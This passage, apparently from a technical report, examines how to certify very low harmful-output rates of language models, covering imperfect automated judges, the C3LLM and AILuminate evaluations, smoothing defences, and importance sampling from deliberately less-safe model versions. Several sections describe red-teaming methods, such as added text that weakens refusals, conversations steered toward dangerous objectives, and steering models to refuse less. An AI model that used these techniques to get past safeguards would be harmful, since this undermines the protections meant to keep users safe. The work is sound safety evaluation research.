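A medical example shows how much can depend on a few labels. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. They estimated the test's specificity from a separate study of 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive and −1.0% if two had.

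Finding no false positives during calibration doesn't remove the problem. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects 1 newborn in 250,000. The test had produced no false positives in 13,000 births. The first positive result is certainly right if the test's false-positive rate is zero, but has only a 4.9% chance of being right if the rate is 1 in 13,000.

### Checking what the judge missed

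The developer can avoid the correction by having people review the flagged conversations. At two minutes each, 1,008 conversations take about 34 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm the eight harmful ones and discard the rest.

The two missed conversations cost much more to deal with. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, reviewers must read about 300,000 of them, chosen at random, and find none harmful. At a dollar each, the review costs $300,000.

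Reviewers need the same number of clean labels with or without an automated judge. The judge only raises the chance that every label is clean. For a model with a harmful-output rate of exactly 10⁻⁵, that chance rises from 5% to 55% if the judge first removes 80% of the harmful conversations.

The bound on the whole model must also include the confirmed cases. At 97.5% confidence for each part, eight confirmed cases in a million give an upper bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and 300,000 unflagged conversations, all labeled harmless, add 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, nearly three times the model's true rate.

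Reviewers could sample more heavily from conversations that a separate program rates as risky. Pinterest samples posts this way, gives every post some chance of selection, and reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This reduces the reviewers' work if the program gives high scores to harmful conversations that the judge missed, but it doesn't help if both miss the same kinds of harm.

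### Measuring sensitivity on known examples

Testers usually estimate sensitivity by running the judge on conversations they already know to be harmful. If it flags 160 out of 200, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with 97.5% confidence that the true value is at least 74%. Dividing the bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for confirmed cases by 0.74 gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the whole model, which is tighter than the bound from 300,000 human labels.

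This shortcut assumes that the judge is as likely to catch a harmful conversation in the sample as one in the collection of examples. Drawing the examples at random from the test distribution would justify the assumption, but at a rate of 10⁻⁵, finding 200 harmful conversations would require drawing about 20 million. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) points out the same difficulty for programs that scan records of AI agents for rule violations.

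To measure how often a judge catches harmful conversations, testers take examples from user reports, earlier flags or conversations written for the purpose. These sources favour harm that someone has already recognised. If the examples represent only half of the harmful conversations that occur, and the judge catches 80% of that half and none of the other, its real sensitivity is 40%. An estimate of the harmful-output rate that assumes 80% sensitivity would then be half the true rate. Collecting more examples from the same sources would make testers more confident in the estimate without correcting the error.

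A developer can partly check for this by leaving one category of harm out while building the judge and then measuring how well the judge detects it. Good results would suggest that the judge can recognise unfamiliar harm, but they wouldn't cover a category that nobody had thought of.

### Statistical methods for imperfect judges

Several recent studies combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set from a language model. Their methods mostly work well at the rates tested, which were far higher than 10⁻⁵.

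Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate confidence intervals for the Rogan–Gladen estimate that allow for uncertainty in both error rates. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with 1,000 judge-labelled and 200 human-labelled answers, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When they used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, the intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

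Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's errors without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the share of the large set that the judge flags and subtracts the average difference between judge and human labels in the small set. If the judge flags 6% of the small set and people flag 4%, the tester subtracts two percentage points from the large-set share. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank models on three benchmarks, with human labels for 5% of the data. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time.

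Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. They also study a version that gives the judge's labels less weight when they are noisy. By their variance formula, the best weighting and an unlimited supply of judge labels reduce the number of human labels needed by the fraction

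p(s − q)² / [(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

For the judge in the worked example, the saving is about 75% when a quarter of the conversations are harmful, but only 0.6% when the harmful rate is 10⁻⁵. At the lower rate, nearly all of the judge's flags are false alarms, so they provide very little information about the rate.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a certification test that accounts for the judge's errors. They use human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, then calculate what share of responses the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the target rate. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share than this, by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both sets of labels. Their simulations used a target of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, with 1,000 trials per setting. They also tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and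 the answers of a small chat model. The method kept wrongful approvals near the intended 5% and, with a good judge, passed more acceptable models than a test using human labels alone.

At a target of 10⁻⁵, 100 human-labelled conversations would almost certainly include no harmful ones, so the tester couldn't estimate sensitivity. If the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even a model that never produced a harmful response would need about 42 million human-labelled harmless conversations for a 50% chance of passing, because of the margin. Testing the model with human labels alone would take 300,000 conversations. By Feng and colleagues' criterion, a judge with 80% sensitivity improves on human labels near this target only if its false-positive rate is below about 1 in 200,000. They acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact methods such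 as Clopper–Pearson.

A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark two models' answers to exam-style questions in mathematics and biology. He scored each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. In biology, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When he used one set of error rates for both models, one corrected comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A developer who retrains a model after a failed test should therefore measure the judge's errors again on the new version.

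### When people disagree about harm

These methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that human labelers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Feng and colleagues leave disagreement to future work and caution that their certificates hold only relative to the human labels. The error rates in both studies therefore exclude uncertainty about whether the labels are correct.

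Reviewers can often disagree, even about fairly concrete faults. In one part of Zhang and colleagues' study, reviewers reported 147 suspected defects in the ordering software, and 85 held up under a second check designed to challenge each finding. It will often be harder to decide whether a reply is harmful than whether the software took an order correctly.

Pinterest validates its measurements against the majority vote of three human labels. Voting reduces careless mistakes, though perhaps not enough to measure very low rates. If each person independently mislabels 1% of harmless conversations as harmful, the majority vote mislabels about 0.03% of them, which is 30 times a harmful-output rate of 10⁻⁵. If all three people misread the policy in the same way, voting doesn't help.

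Disagreement has a larger effect at low rates because borderline conversations can outnumber clearly harmful ones. When Pinterest's policy experts examine the language model's false positives, they usually find borderline material and rarely anything plainly harmless. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are clearly harmful and 100 are borderline. The harmful-output rate is 1 in 100,000 if the policy treats the borderline cases as harmless and 11 in 100,000 if it treats them as harmful. A larger sample would measure both rates more precisely but wouldn't show which one to use. The developer could publish both rates so the approving body can see how much depends on the disputed cases.

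### Harm that depends on the user or builds up

A judge sometimes can't label a conversation correctly from its text alone. A dose that is safe for most adults may injure someone with kidney disease, and the judge won't know about the disease unless the user mentions it. The policy could require the judge to consider only what the user has disclosed. This makes labels more consistent, but the certificate then excludes harm to users who didn't disclose their condition. If the judge instead assumes that every user is vulnerable, it will flag a lot of ordinary advice.

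Even when the user discloses something important, the judge has to connect it with the rest of the conversation. One user in Zhang and colleagues' tests asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the software to confirm the order anyway. To respond safely, the software had to check the items in the cart against the allergy. The judge recorded the problem under "brand voice" because its scoring scheme had no category for safety. The judge sometimes caught faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, but almost never those that required following the whole conversation.

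A conversation can also cause harm without containing a harmful response. For example, a user might eat a little less each day while the model encourages each reduction. Each reply might seem harmless, but together they support a dangerous diet. If the policy requires the judge to consider each response separately, even a perfectly accurate judge will label this conversation harmless.

The policy can include such cases by requiring the judge to consider each response together with everything before it. The response that makes the diet dangerous would then count as harmful. Reviewers may disagree about which response that was, but measuring the conversation rate only requires them to agree that the conversation contained one.

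Labelling each conversation by itself will miss harm that builds up over several conversations. To catch it, the tester would need to count each user as one trial, as with clustered failures, and label everything the user discussed with the model over a period such as a month. Reviewing each history would take far longer than two minutes.

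## Certificates computed for language models so far

Researchers who certify language models have mostly worked with harmful-output rates of several percent or more, where even 50 conversations are an informative sample. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 has little effect on a test in which most conversations turn harmful, but it can ruin a test for a rate of 10⁻⁵.

Some certificates for language models cover a distribution of inputs, like the bounds described above. Others cover every input in a stated set. These don't depend on how often people use each input, which makes them attractive when nobody knows the usage distribution. So far, however, researchers have achieved them only for very narrow sets of inputs or for one exact reply at a time.

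### C3LLM: harmful conversations drawn from a graph

Wang and colleagues presented their certification method, C3LLM, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They began with 68 scenarios from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each scenario has one dangerous objective; 28 concern chemical or biological harm and 40 concern cybercrime. For each scenario, they used three language models to write questions that relate to the objective but are less harmful than asking for it outright, and kept 100 of the questions.

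The 100 questions form a graph. Two questions have a link if a program that compares meanings rates them as similar but not nearly identical. A test conversation consists of five different questions from the graph, which Wang and colleagues draw in one of four ways:

- at random, sometimes with added text meant to weaken the model's refusals;
- along the links, so that each question relates to the one before;
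- along the links, with a last question close to the dangerous objective;
- along the links, with choices that depend on whether the model refused the previous question.

Wang and colleagues combined 68 scenarios with four ways of drawing questions to get 272 distributions. For each distribution, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and calculated a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the harmful-output rate. This took 13,600 conversations per model.

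The table gives their results for cybercrime. Each entry is a median over the 40 scenarios, and the columns show the ways of drawing questions that gave each model its lowest and highest results.

| Model | Lowest median interval | Highest median interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
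| Mistral Large | 40.3–69.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2–75.3% | 72.1–93.5% |

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova Premier's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content, so its certificates apply to the model with those guardrails switched on. Amazon makes Nova Premier, employs three of the paper's six authors, and supported the research with a gift.

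For most of these models, the method of drawing questions strongly affects the bounds. Claude Sonnet 4's highest interval barely overlaps its lowest, even though the scenarios and the judge are the same. When Wang and colleagues lengthened conversations from one question to nine in a single scenario, the bounds generally rose for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and changed little for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large.

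### Proving danger and proving safety

DeepSeek-R1's highest interval corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50, which is strong evidence of danger. Wang and colleagues don't report checking the labels from their judge, GPT-4o, against human ones. But even if GPT-4o wrongly flagged a fifth of all harmless conversations, correcting for that would reduce the lower bound only from 72% to 65%.

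The best possible result, no harmful responses in 50 conversations, is much less informative because the upper limit is still 7.1% (5.8% for a one-sided limit). A model with a true rate of 1% has a 61% chance of producing no harmful responses in 50 conversations, and a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance. The test can't reliably distinguish either model from one with a rate of one in a million.

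Three harmful conversations out of 50 are enough to put the lower limit above 1%. Putting the upper limit below 1% takes 368 conversations with no harmful response, and putting it below 0.1% takes 3,688. Reaching the 0.1% limit for all 272 distributions would have taken about a million conversations per model. These would cost about $20,000 at 2 cents each, as in the earlier cost example, so the weak upper limits come mainly from the choice of sample size. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because their intervals narrowed only slowly with larger samples. A sample of 50 is reasonable for ranking models whose rates differ by tens of percentage points, but it is far too small to support a claim that a rate is low.

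Whatever the sample size, someone who wants to prove danger can choose any single distribution that exposes it, while a developer who wants to prove safety needs one that covers what users will do. Even a million clean conversations from these graphs would show only that the model responds safely to sequences drawn from 100 questions per scenario. Wang and colleagues assume that any language model will produce a catastrophic response somewhere in a large enough space of conversations, so they measure how often this happens and use the results to compare models.

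### Why a median of intervals isn't an interval

Wang and colleagues summarise each group of scenarios by taking the medians of the lower and upper confidence limits separately. The 95% confidence level applies only to the interval for each scenario, so the two medians do not form a 95% confidence interval for the group.

Suppose a model's harmful-output rate is zero in 21 of 40 scenarios and 50% in the other 19. The median interval would run from 0 to 7.1%, although the model would produce harm in almost a quarter of all test conversations. Similarly, Nova Premier's median interval for cybercrime starts at or near zero under all four ways of drawing questions. But Wang and colleagues report that in 44 of the 160 cybercrime distributions, its certified lower limit was more than 5 percentage points above the harmful share found by asking each question on its own. In each of those 44, at least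 7 of the 50 conversations must have been harmful.

The median can be a result that no single test could produce. For 30 scenarios about other illegal activities, Claude Sonnet 4 has a median interval of 0–8.9% under one distribution. With 50 conversations, the upper limit is 7.1% if none is harmful and 10.6% if one is. These are the two middle values across the 30 scenarios, and 8.9% is their average.

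An approving body that wants one figure for cybercrime could ask for the average rate across the 40 scenarios. The tester would pool all 2,000 conversations, and if none were harmful, the upper limit on that average would be 0.18%. A single bad scenario would not show in the pooled figure, so the body would need the separate intervals as well. It would also have to allow for the number of intervals, because at 95% confidence up to about 80 of the 1,632 intervals across six models could be expected to miss the true rate.

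### Certificates for bias and a language for writing specifications

Some of the same researchers had already certified models for bias in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They used sets of prompts that differed only in the demographic group mentioned, such as a sentence about a man and the same sentence about a woman. A trial failed if a program detected bias when comparing the model's replies. They used 250 partial sentences about professions to test for gender bias and 48 stereotypes to test for racial bias. They placed a randomly generated passage before each set of prompts and drew 50 passages for each certificate.

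These certificates bound the probability of an unbiased reply, so higher is better. If all 50 sampled replies are unbiased, the lower limit is 93%, which corresponds to the 7.1% upper limit on harm. Averages over many certificates show that the result depends strongly on the distribution. On the profession sentences, Mistral-7B was unbiased every time with no added passage. Its average interval was 92–100% with passages of random tokens, but 22–42% with passages assembled from known ways of weakening a model's safeguards. GPT-4 was unbiased 99.8% of the time with no added passage, and its average interval with the assembled passages was 80–96%.

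The program that detected gender bias agreed with people's judgment in 76% of cases. It disagreed in the other 24%, which is more than three times the 7% bias rate that can't be ruled out even when the program detects no bias in a run. Even a run with no detected bias is therefore weak evidence of how often people would see bias. The certificates also count a refusal to answer as unbiased, so a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect certificate. Chaudhary and colleagues accept refusals as a defence against hostile prompts but note that a neutral, useful answer might be better.

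Each of these studies needed its own code for generating test prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for this task. A Lumos program defines a graph of questions or concepts, the probability of selecting each part of it, and the rules for turning a selection into a prompt. The software then draws independent samples and calculates the interval. Lumos can express both the bias tests and the conversations from C3LLM, and a tester can change a distribution without rewriting the rest of the program.

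This could help a regulator, who could read the program to see exactly which distribution a certificate covers. It would also make a tester less likely to introduce dependence between samples by accident.

The main results in *Lumos* again show harmful behavior. The image-interpreting model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe driving responses at least 90% of the time in scenes with right turns in the rain. The small language model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts designed to extract it. For the email test, *Lumos* also used a program that calculates guarantees over all the replies a model could give to one prompt, then sampled prompts to extend the result to a distribution of prompts.

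### Bounds that hold for every prompt

*Lumos* argues that practical certification has to be statistical, because the space of inputs is so large that some failures are inevitable. Domain certification, described in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025), instead limits the probability that a model gives a particular reply, whatever the prompt.

Their example is a health service that wants its chatbot to discuss only health. The developer trains a second, much smaller model, called the guide, only on text about health. The guide never sees the user's prompt. When the main model proposes a reply, the system compares the probability that each model gives to that exact text. It releases the reply only if

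L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where L(y|x) is the probability that the main model gives reply y to prompt x, G(y) is the guide's probability for y, N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a limit that the developer sets. If a reply fails the test, the system tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee follows directly from this rule. The system can release y on a given attempt only if the main model's probability of producing it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T attempts, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most

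T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear in this expression, so no wording of the prompt can push the probability any higher.

Suppose k is 3, the system makes one attempt, and the guide gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 1 in 20. The limit is then 8/20, or 0.4, per token, and 0.4³⁰, or about one in a trillion, for a 30-token reply. If the guide gives each token of a health reply a probability of 1 in 5, the limit per token is above 1, so it does not restrict the reply.

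Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, medical questions and computer science news. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of suitable replies. For 95% of the off-topic replies in their test data, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰. Sampling a practical number of conversations could not establish a limit this low.

#### From one reply to all harmful replies

A limit on the probability of one exact reply is much weaker than a limit on the probability of harm, because a model can convey the same harmful content in a huge number of wordings. If each of the 30 tokens had just four acceptable choices, there would be 4³⁰ versions of the reply, or about 10¹⁸. With a limit of one in a trillion for each version, the limits add up to over a million, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

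Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every forbidden reply or add up the limits over all of them. They instead report the highest limit for any reply in a finite set of off-topic examples. They suggest that a service handling ten requests a second could aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic reply from such a set per year. That calculation works for a single reply, but if the set contained 10,000 replies, each at the limit, the guarantee would allow about 3,000 of them a year.

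The method also makes the model considerably less useful. On a medical benchmark, the unrestricted model answered 73.4% of questions correctly. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the off-topic examples, the system answered correctly and accepted the correct answer for 66.7% of questions. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the figure fell to 47.7%. The developer also has to train the guide and run it on every reply.

A reply can be on topic and still be harmful. The guide captures meaning only to a limited extent, and Emde and colleagues expect that it often couldn't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A correct dose and a dangerous one could both look like ordinary medical text. The guide also ignores the prompt. "Once a year" is a sensible answer about filing taxes, but a tax chatbot could also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. The method suits a service with a narrow purpose,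 but a general chat model has hardly any off-topic replies to exclude.

### Guarantees for slightly altered prompts

Smoothing certificates cover every prompt within a small number of changes from a known one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to detectors that classify prompts as harmful or not. The system runs the detector on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and flags the prompt if the detector classifies a large enough share of the copies as harmful.

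In one version, the system hides each token with probability b. If someone changes d tokens, there is a probability of b^d that a random copy hides all of them, which leaves no trace of the change. If the detector flags a share q of the copies of the original prompt, it must therefore flag at least

q − (1 − b^d)

of the copies of the changed prompt. When b is 0.1 and the detector flags every copy of the original, changing two tokens could reduce the guaranteed share to 1%. Changing four could reduce it to 0.01%.

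To get useful guarantees from such small shares, Chen and colleagues flag a prompt if at least 46 in a million copies look harmful. When b is 0.1, this version can't guarantee detection after more than four changes at that threshold. They chose the threshold using harmless prompts but caution that this doesn't independently estimate how often the system would flag harmless prompts in general. When they raised the threshold to 10% in six representative settings, the average number of changes covered by the guarantee fell to zero.

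For 50 harmful prompts and a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.00 changed tokens. Replacing tokens at random instead of hiding them raised the average to 2.02. Each certificate required a million altered copies, for a total of 50 million. Chen and colleagues judged that about three changes were usually enough to remove the harmful meaning, so a better calculation could not extend the guarantee much on such short prompts.

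The guarantee covers at most two changed tokens, but people can rephrase a request completely. It also excludes inserted and deleted tokens. It applies to the detector's decision about the prompt, so it does not limit what the chat model says if a harmful request gets past the detector. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees do not certify the safety of an entire deployed system.

#### Guarantees that depend on an assumption

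SmoothLLM, an earlier method, alters characters in the prompt, runs the chat model on several altered copies and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its formal guarantee. If each altered copy independently has a probability a of not leading to a harmful response, the probability that at least half of N copies are harmless is

Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, adding the terms from t = N/2, rounded up, to N.

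With ten copies and an a of 80%, this is 99.4%.

The calculation of *a* assumes that text added to a prompt to defeat the model's safeguards stops working entirely once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate of such text falls gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption, which allows the text to keep working with some small probability. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but the probability comes from experiments with known types of hostile prompts and could be different for a new type.

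#### Guarantees over several turns

A guarantee for one message weakens as a conversation gets longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts with p, the lowest probability that a model stays safe for one more turn. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for k turns is then pᵏ. If p is 95%, that is about 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty.

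One attempt to improve on this groups similar conversations and calculates separate guarantees for staying within a group and for moving between groups. In the example given, the guaranteed share of 20-turn conversations without harm rises from 12% to 24%, which still allows harm in up to 76% of them.

A second proposed improvement relies on a property the paper calls safety persistence. A model has it if, from every safe point in a conversation, with probability at least β, the next turn is safe and keeps a set share of its distance from unsafe territory. The paper replaces pᵏ with βᵏ and describes this as an improvement when β is larger than p. But β can't exceed the true value of p, because a turn can't be more likely to meet both conditions than to be safe. It can look larger only if the tester has underestimated p.

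The formal guarantee covers only small edits to reference messages, and the main experiments allowed five changed characters per message. Liu and colleagues also tested six models with conversations that gradually steered towards harm. The rate at which the models stayed safe was 19 to 30 percentage points above the calculated bound. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the guarantee extends to such conversations, which fall outside the set it covers.

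### AILuminate: an industry grade

The AILuminate benchmark is the nearest thing to an industry-wide safety grade for chat models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released version 1.0 in December 2024 and version 1.1, which added French, in February 2025. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, mass-casualty weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law.

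For version 1.0, MLCommons collected 24,000 prompts written by people. It uses 12,000 for practice and keeps the other 12,000 hidden for official tests, so that developers can't train their models on them. A group of language models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's policy.

The five grades depend on the share of responses that violate the policy. Four of the grades compare the model with a reference made from openly available models.

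| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |

If the reference violated the policy on 2% of prompts, a model could violate it on up to 3% and still be graded Good. A change in the reference could also change a model's grade even if the model stayed the same.

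Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and it applies to the observed share of violations. With 12,000 prompts, a model could have 11 violations and still be graded Excellent. If the prompts were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% upper bound would then be 0.15%, which is above the limit. With no violations, the bound would be 0.025% (1 in 4,000) for all 12,000 prompts and 0.3% for a single category of 1,000 prompts.

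That larger population would consist of single messages written to invite a harmful response, in the proportions MLCommons chose for its categories. It leaves out harm that develops over several turns and harm that follows from an innocent question. The percentages therefore describe how a model responds to one message asking for something hazardous, and don't measure the share of users' conversations that turn harmful.

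## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

A zero-failure test needs about three million clean conversations to show that a harmful-output rate is below one in a million. Researchers have tried to use far fewer by drawing on more information than the judge's verdicts, such as the probability the model assigns to each token of its reply. Their upper estimates all depend on an assumption that plain sampling doesn't need.

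Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave an early general statement of the problem. The tester wants to know how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn from a precisely specified distribution, even when the property is too rare to appear in a random sample.

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on tiny language models of one, two and four layers. They drew the inputs, which were random strings of tokens, from eight simple distributions. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. The models were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, which gave close approximations of the true rates. Each method had to estimate rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ using the equivalent of 65,536 runs. At the lowest of these rates, the approximation of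 the true rate was itself based on about four occurrences.

### Sampling where harm is likelier

In importance sampling, the tester draws conversations from a distribution Q in which harm is more common than in the test distribution P, then corrects for having done so. The estimated rate from k conversations is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), adding the terms for i = 1 to k,

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if conversation xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The ratio P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ) is the conversation's weight. A conversation that is 500 times as common in the sample as in the test distribution counts for 1/500. The same weights could carry a result over to a different population of users, if the tester knew both distributions.

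Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is about drug doses, and the model responds harmfully in 1 in 1,000 of those and never elsewhere. The harmful-output rate is one in a million, and a plain sample of 10,000 conversations would contain no harm 99% of the time. The tester instead draws 5,000 conversations about doses and 5,000 about other subjects. Dose conversations make up 0.1% of the test distribution and 50% of the sample, so each has a weight of 0.002. On average five are harmful, and the estimate is

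5 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶,

with a standard error of about 0.45 × 10⁻⁶. That is a useful estimate from a sample 300 times smaller than the zero-failure test requires.

Now suppose the model also responds harmfully in 1 in 100,000 of the other conversations, in a way the tester hasn't thought of. The true rate is then 11 in a million. But there is a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 other conversations contains a harmful response, in which case the tester reports the same estimate of one in a million with the same small standard error. The true rate is more than 20 standard errors above that estimate. The standard error is calculated only from failures in the sample, so it can't reflect a type of failure that never appeared.

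In the remaining 5% of tests, at least one of the unexpected failures appears. Its weight is about 2, which raises the estimate to roughly 200 in a million, 18 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the correct rate over many tests, but the estimate from almost any single test will be badly wrong.

A tester can calculate a valid upper bound from a sample like this, but it will be no tighter than the bound from a plain sample of the same size. If none of n conversations drawn from Q is harmful, the rule of three limits the rate under Q to 3/n. The rate under P could be higher by a factor of up to W, the largest weight of any conversation, so the bound for P is 3W/n. W can't be smaller than 1, because the probabilities in P and in Q each add up to 1. In the example W is about 2, so 10,000 clean conversations would give a bound of 6 in 10,000, compared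 with 3 in 10,000 from a plain sample. Sampling from Q therefore reduces the number of conversations needed only if the tester knows where the harm is concentrated.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling did better than the alternatives. It searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, and it tended to give an estimate of zero when it found none. They note that such a search would fail on a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. The probability of a chosen code could still be estimated by treating the codes as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it.

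Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need an example of the failure. The better one splits each of n recorded internal states of the model into two parts and recombines them into n² artificial states. 65,536 recorded states give 4.3 billion combinations, enough to see very rare events. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and it was less accurate than importance sampling.

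### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to chat models' replies to estimate how often a model would answer a fixed prompt harmfully.

They first showed that testers who read one reply per prompt miss many of the requests that can produce a harmful answer. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no added text to weaken the safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomly sampled tokens, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

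To avoid sampling 10,000 replies every time, Angell and colleagues adjust the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, and sample from this adjusted version. They weight each harmful reply by the probability of that exact text under the original model divided by its probability under the adjusted one. They can calculate both from the token probabilities.

A stronger adjustment produces harmful replies more often but makes them less like the original model's, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. Angell and colleagues look for a compromise by blending the token probabilities of the original and less safe versions, or by letting the less safe version write only the first few tokens.

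With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with the rates measured from 10,000 plain replies. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling in these tests, and 500 could be enough for a rate near 10⁻⁴. The comparison cannot check rates below about that level, because 10,000 replies with no harmful output only put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate, and requests for which plain sampling had found no harm were left out. The method also produces much lower estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, and nobody has tested whether those are right.

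Even if that figure is right, it applies to a single wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The most harmful rewording of the Phi-4 request had an estimated rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 300 million times higher. For the model Qwen2.5 7B, the estimate for the same request rose from zero to 14%. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful replies. Estimating the rate for a request therefore requires sampling different wordings of it as well as the model's replies.

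Importance sampling requires that every reply the original model could give is also possible under the version the tester samples from. Blending in the original model's probabilities satisfies this requirement, but some harmful replies could still be so unlikely that they practically never appear in the sample. If each token's probability is half from the original model and half from the other version, the weight of a 100-token reply could in theory reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

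A version of the model that refuses less often may be no more likely to fail in ways unrelated to refusing, such as confidently stating a wrong dose. Angell and colleagues built separate versions to estimate how often models flatter users or invent facts, so a tester needs some idea of each type of failure in advance. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside body may not have. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Extending them to whole conversations would require a simulated user.

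### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another way to reach a rare event is to divide it into steps that are each common. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapt a method called adaptive multilevel splitting. It gives every sample a score s for how close it is to failure, and sets a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure threshold. The probability of failure is then the product of the probabilities of passing each threshold after passing the one before:

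P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) × …

At each stage, the program discards the samples below the threshold, copies the others and varies the copies at random before setting the next threshold. If half of the samples pass at each stage, a thousand samples are enough to measure that probability fairly well, and 20 stages reach a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

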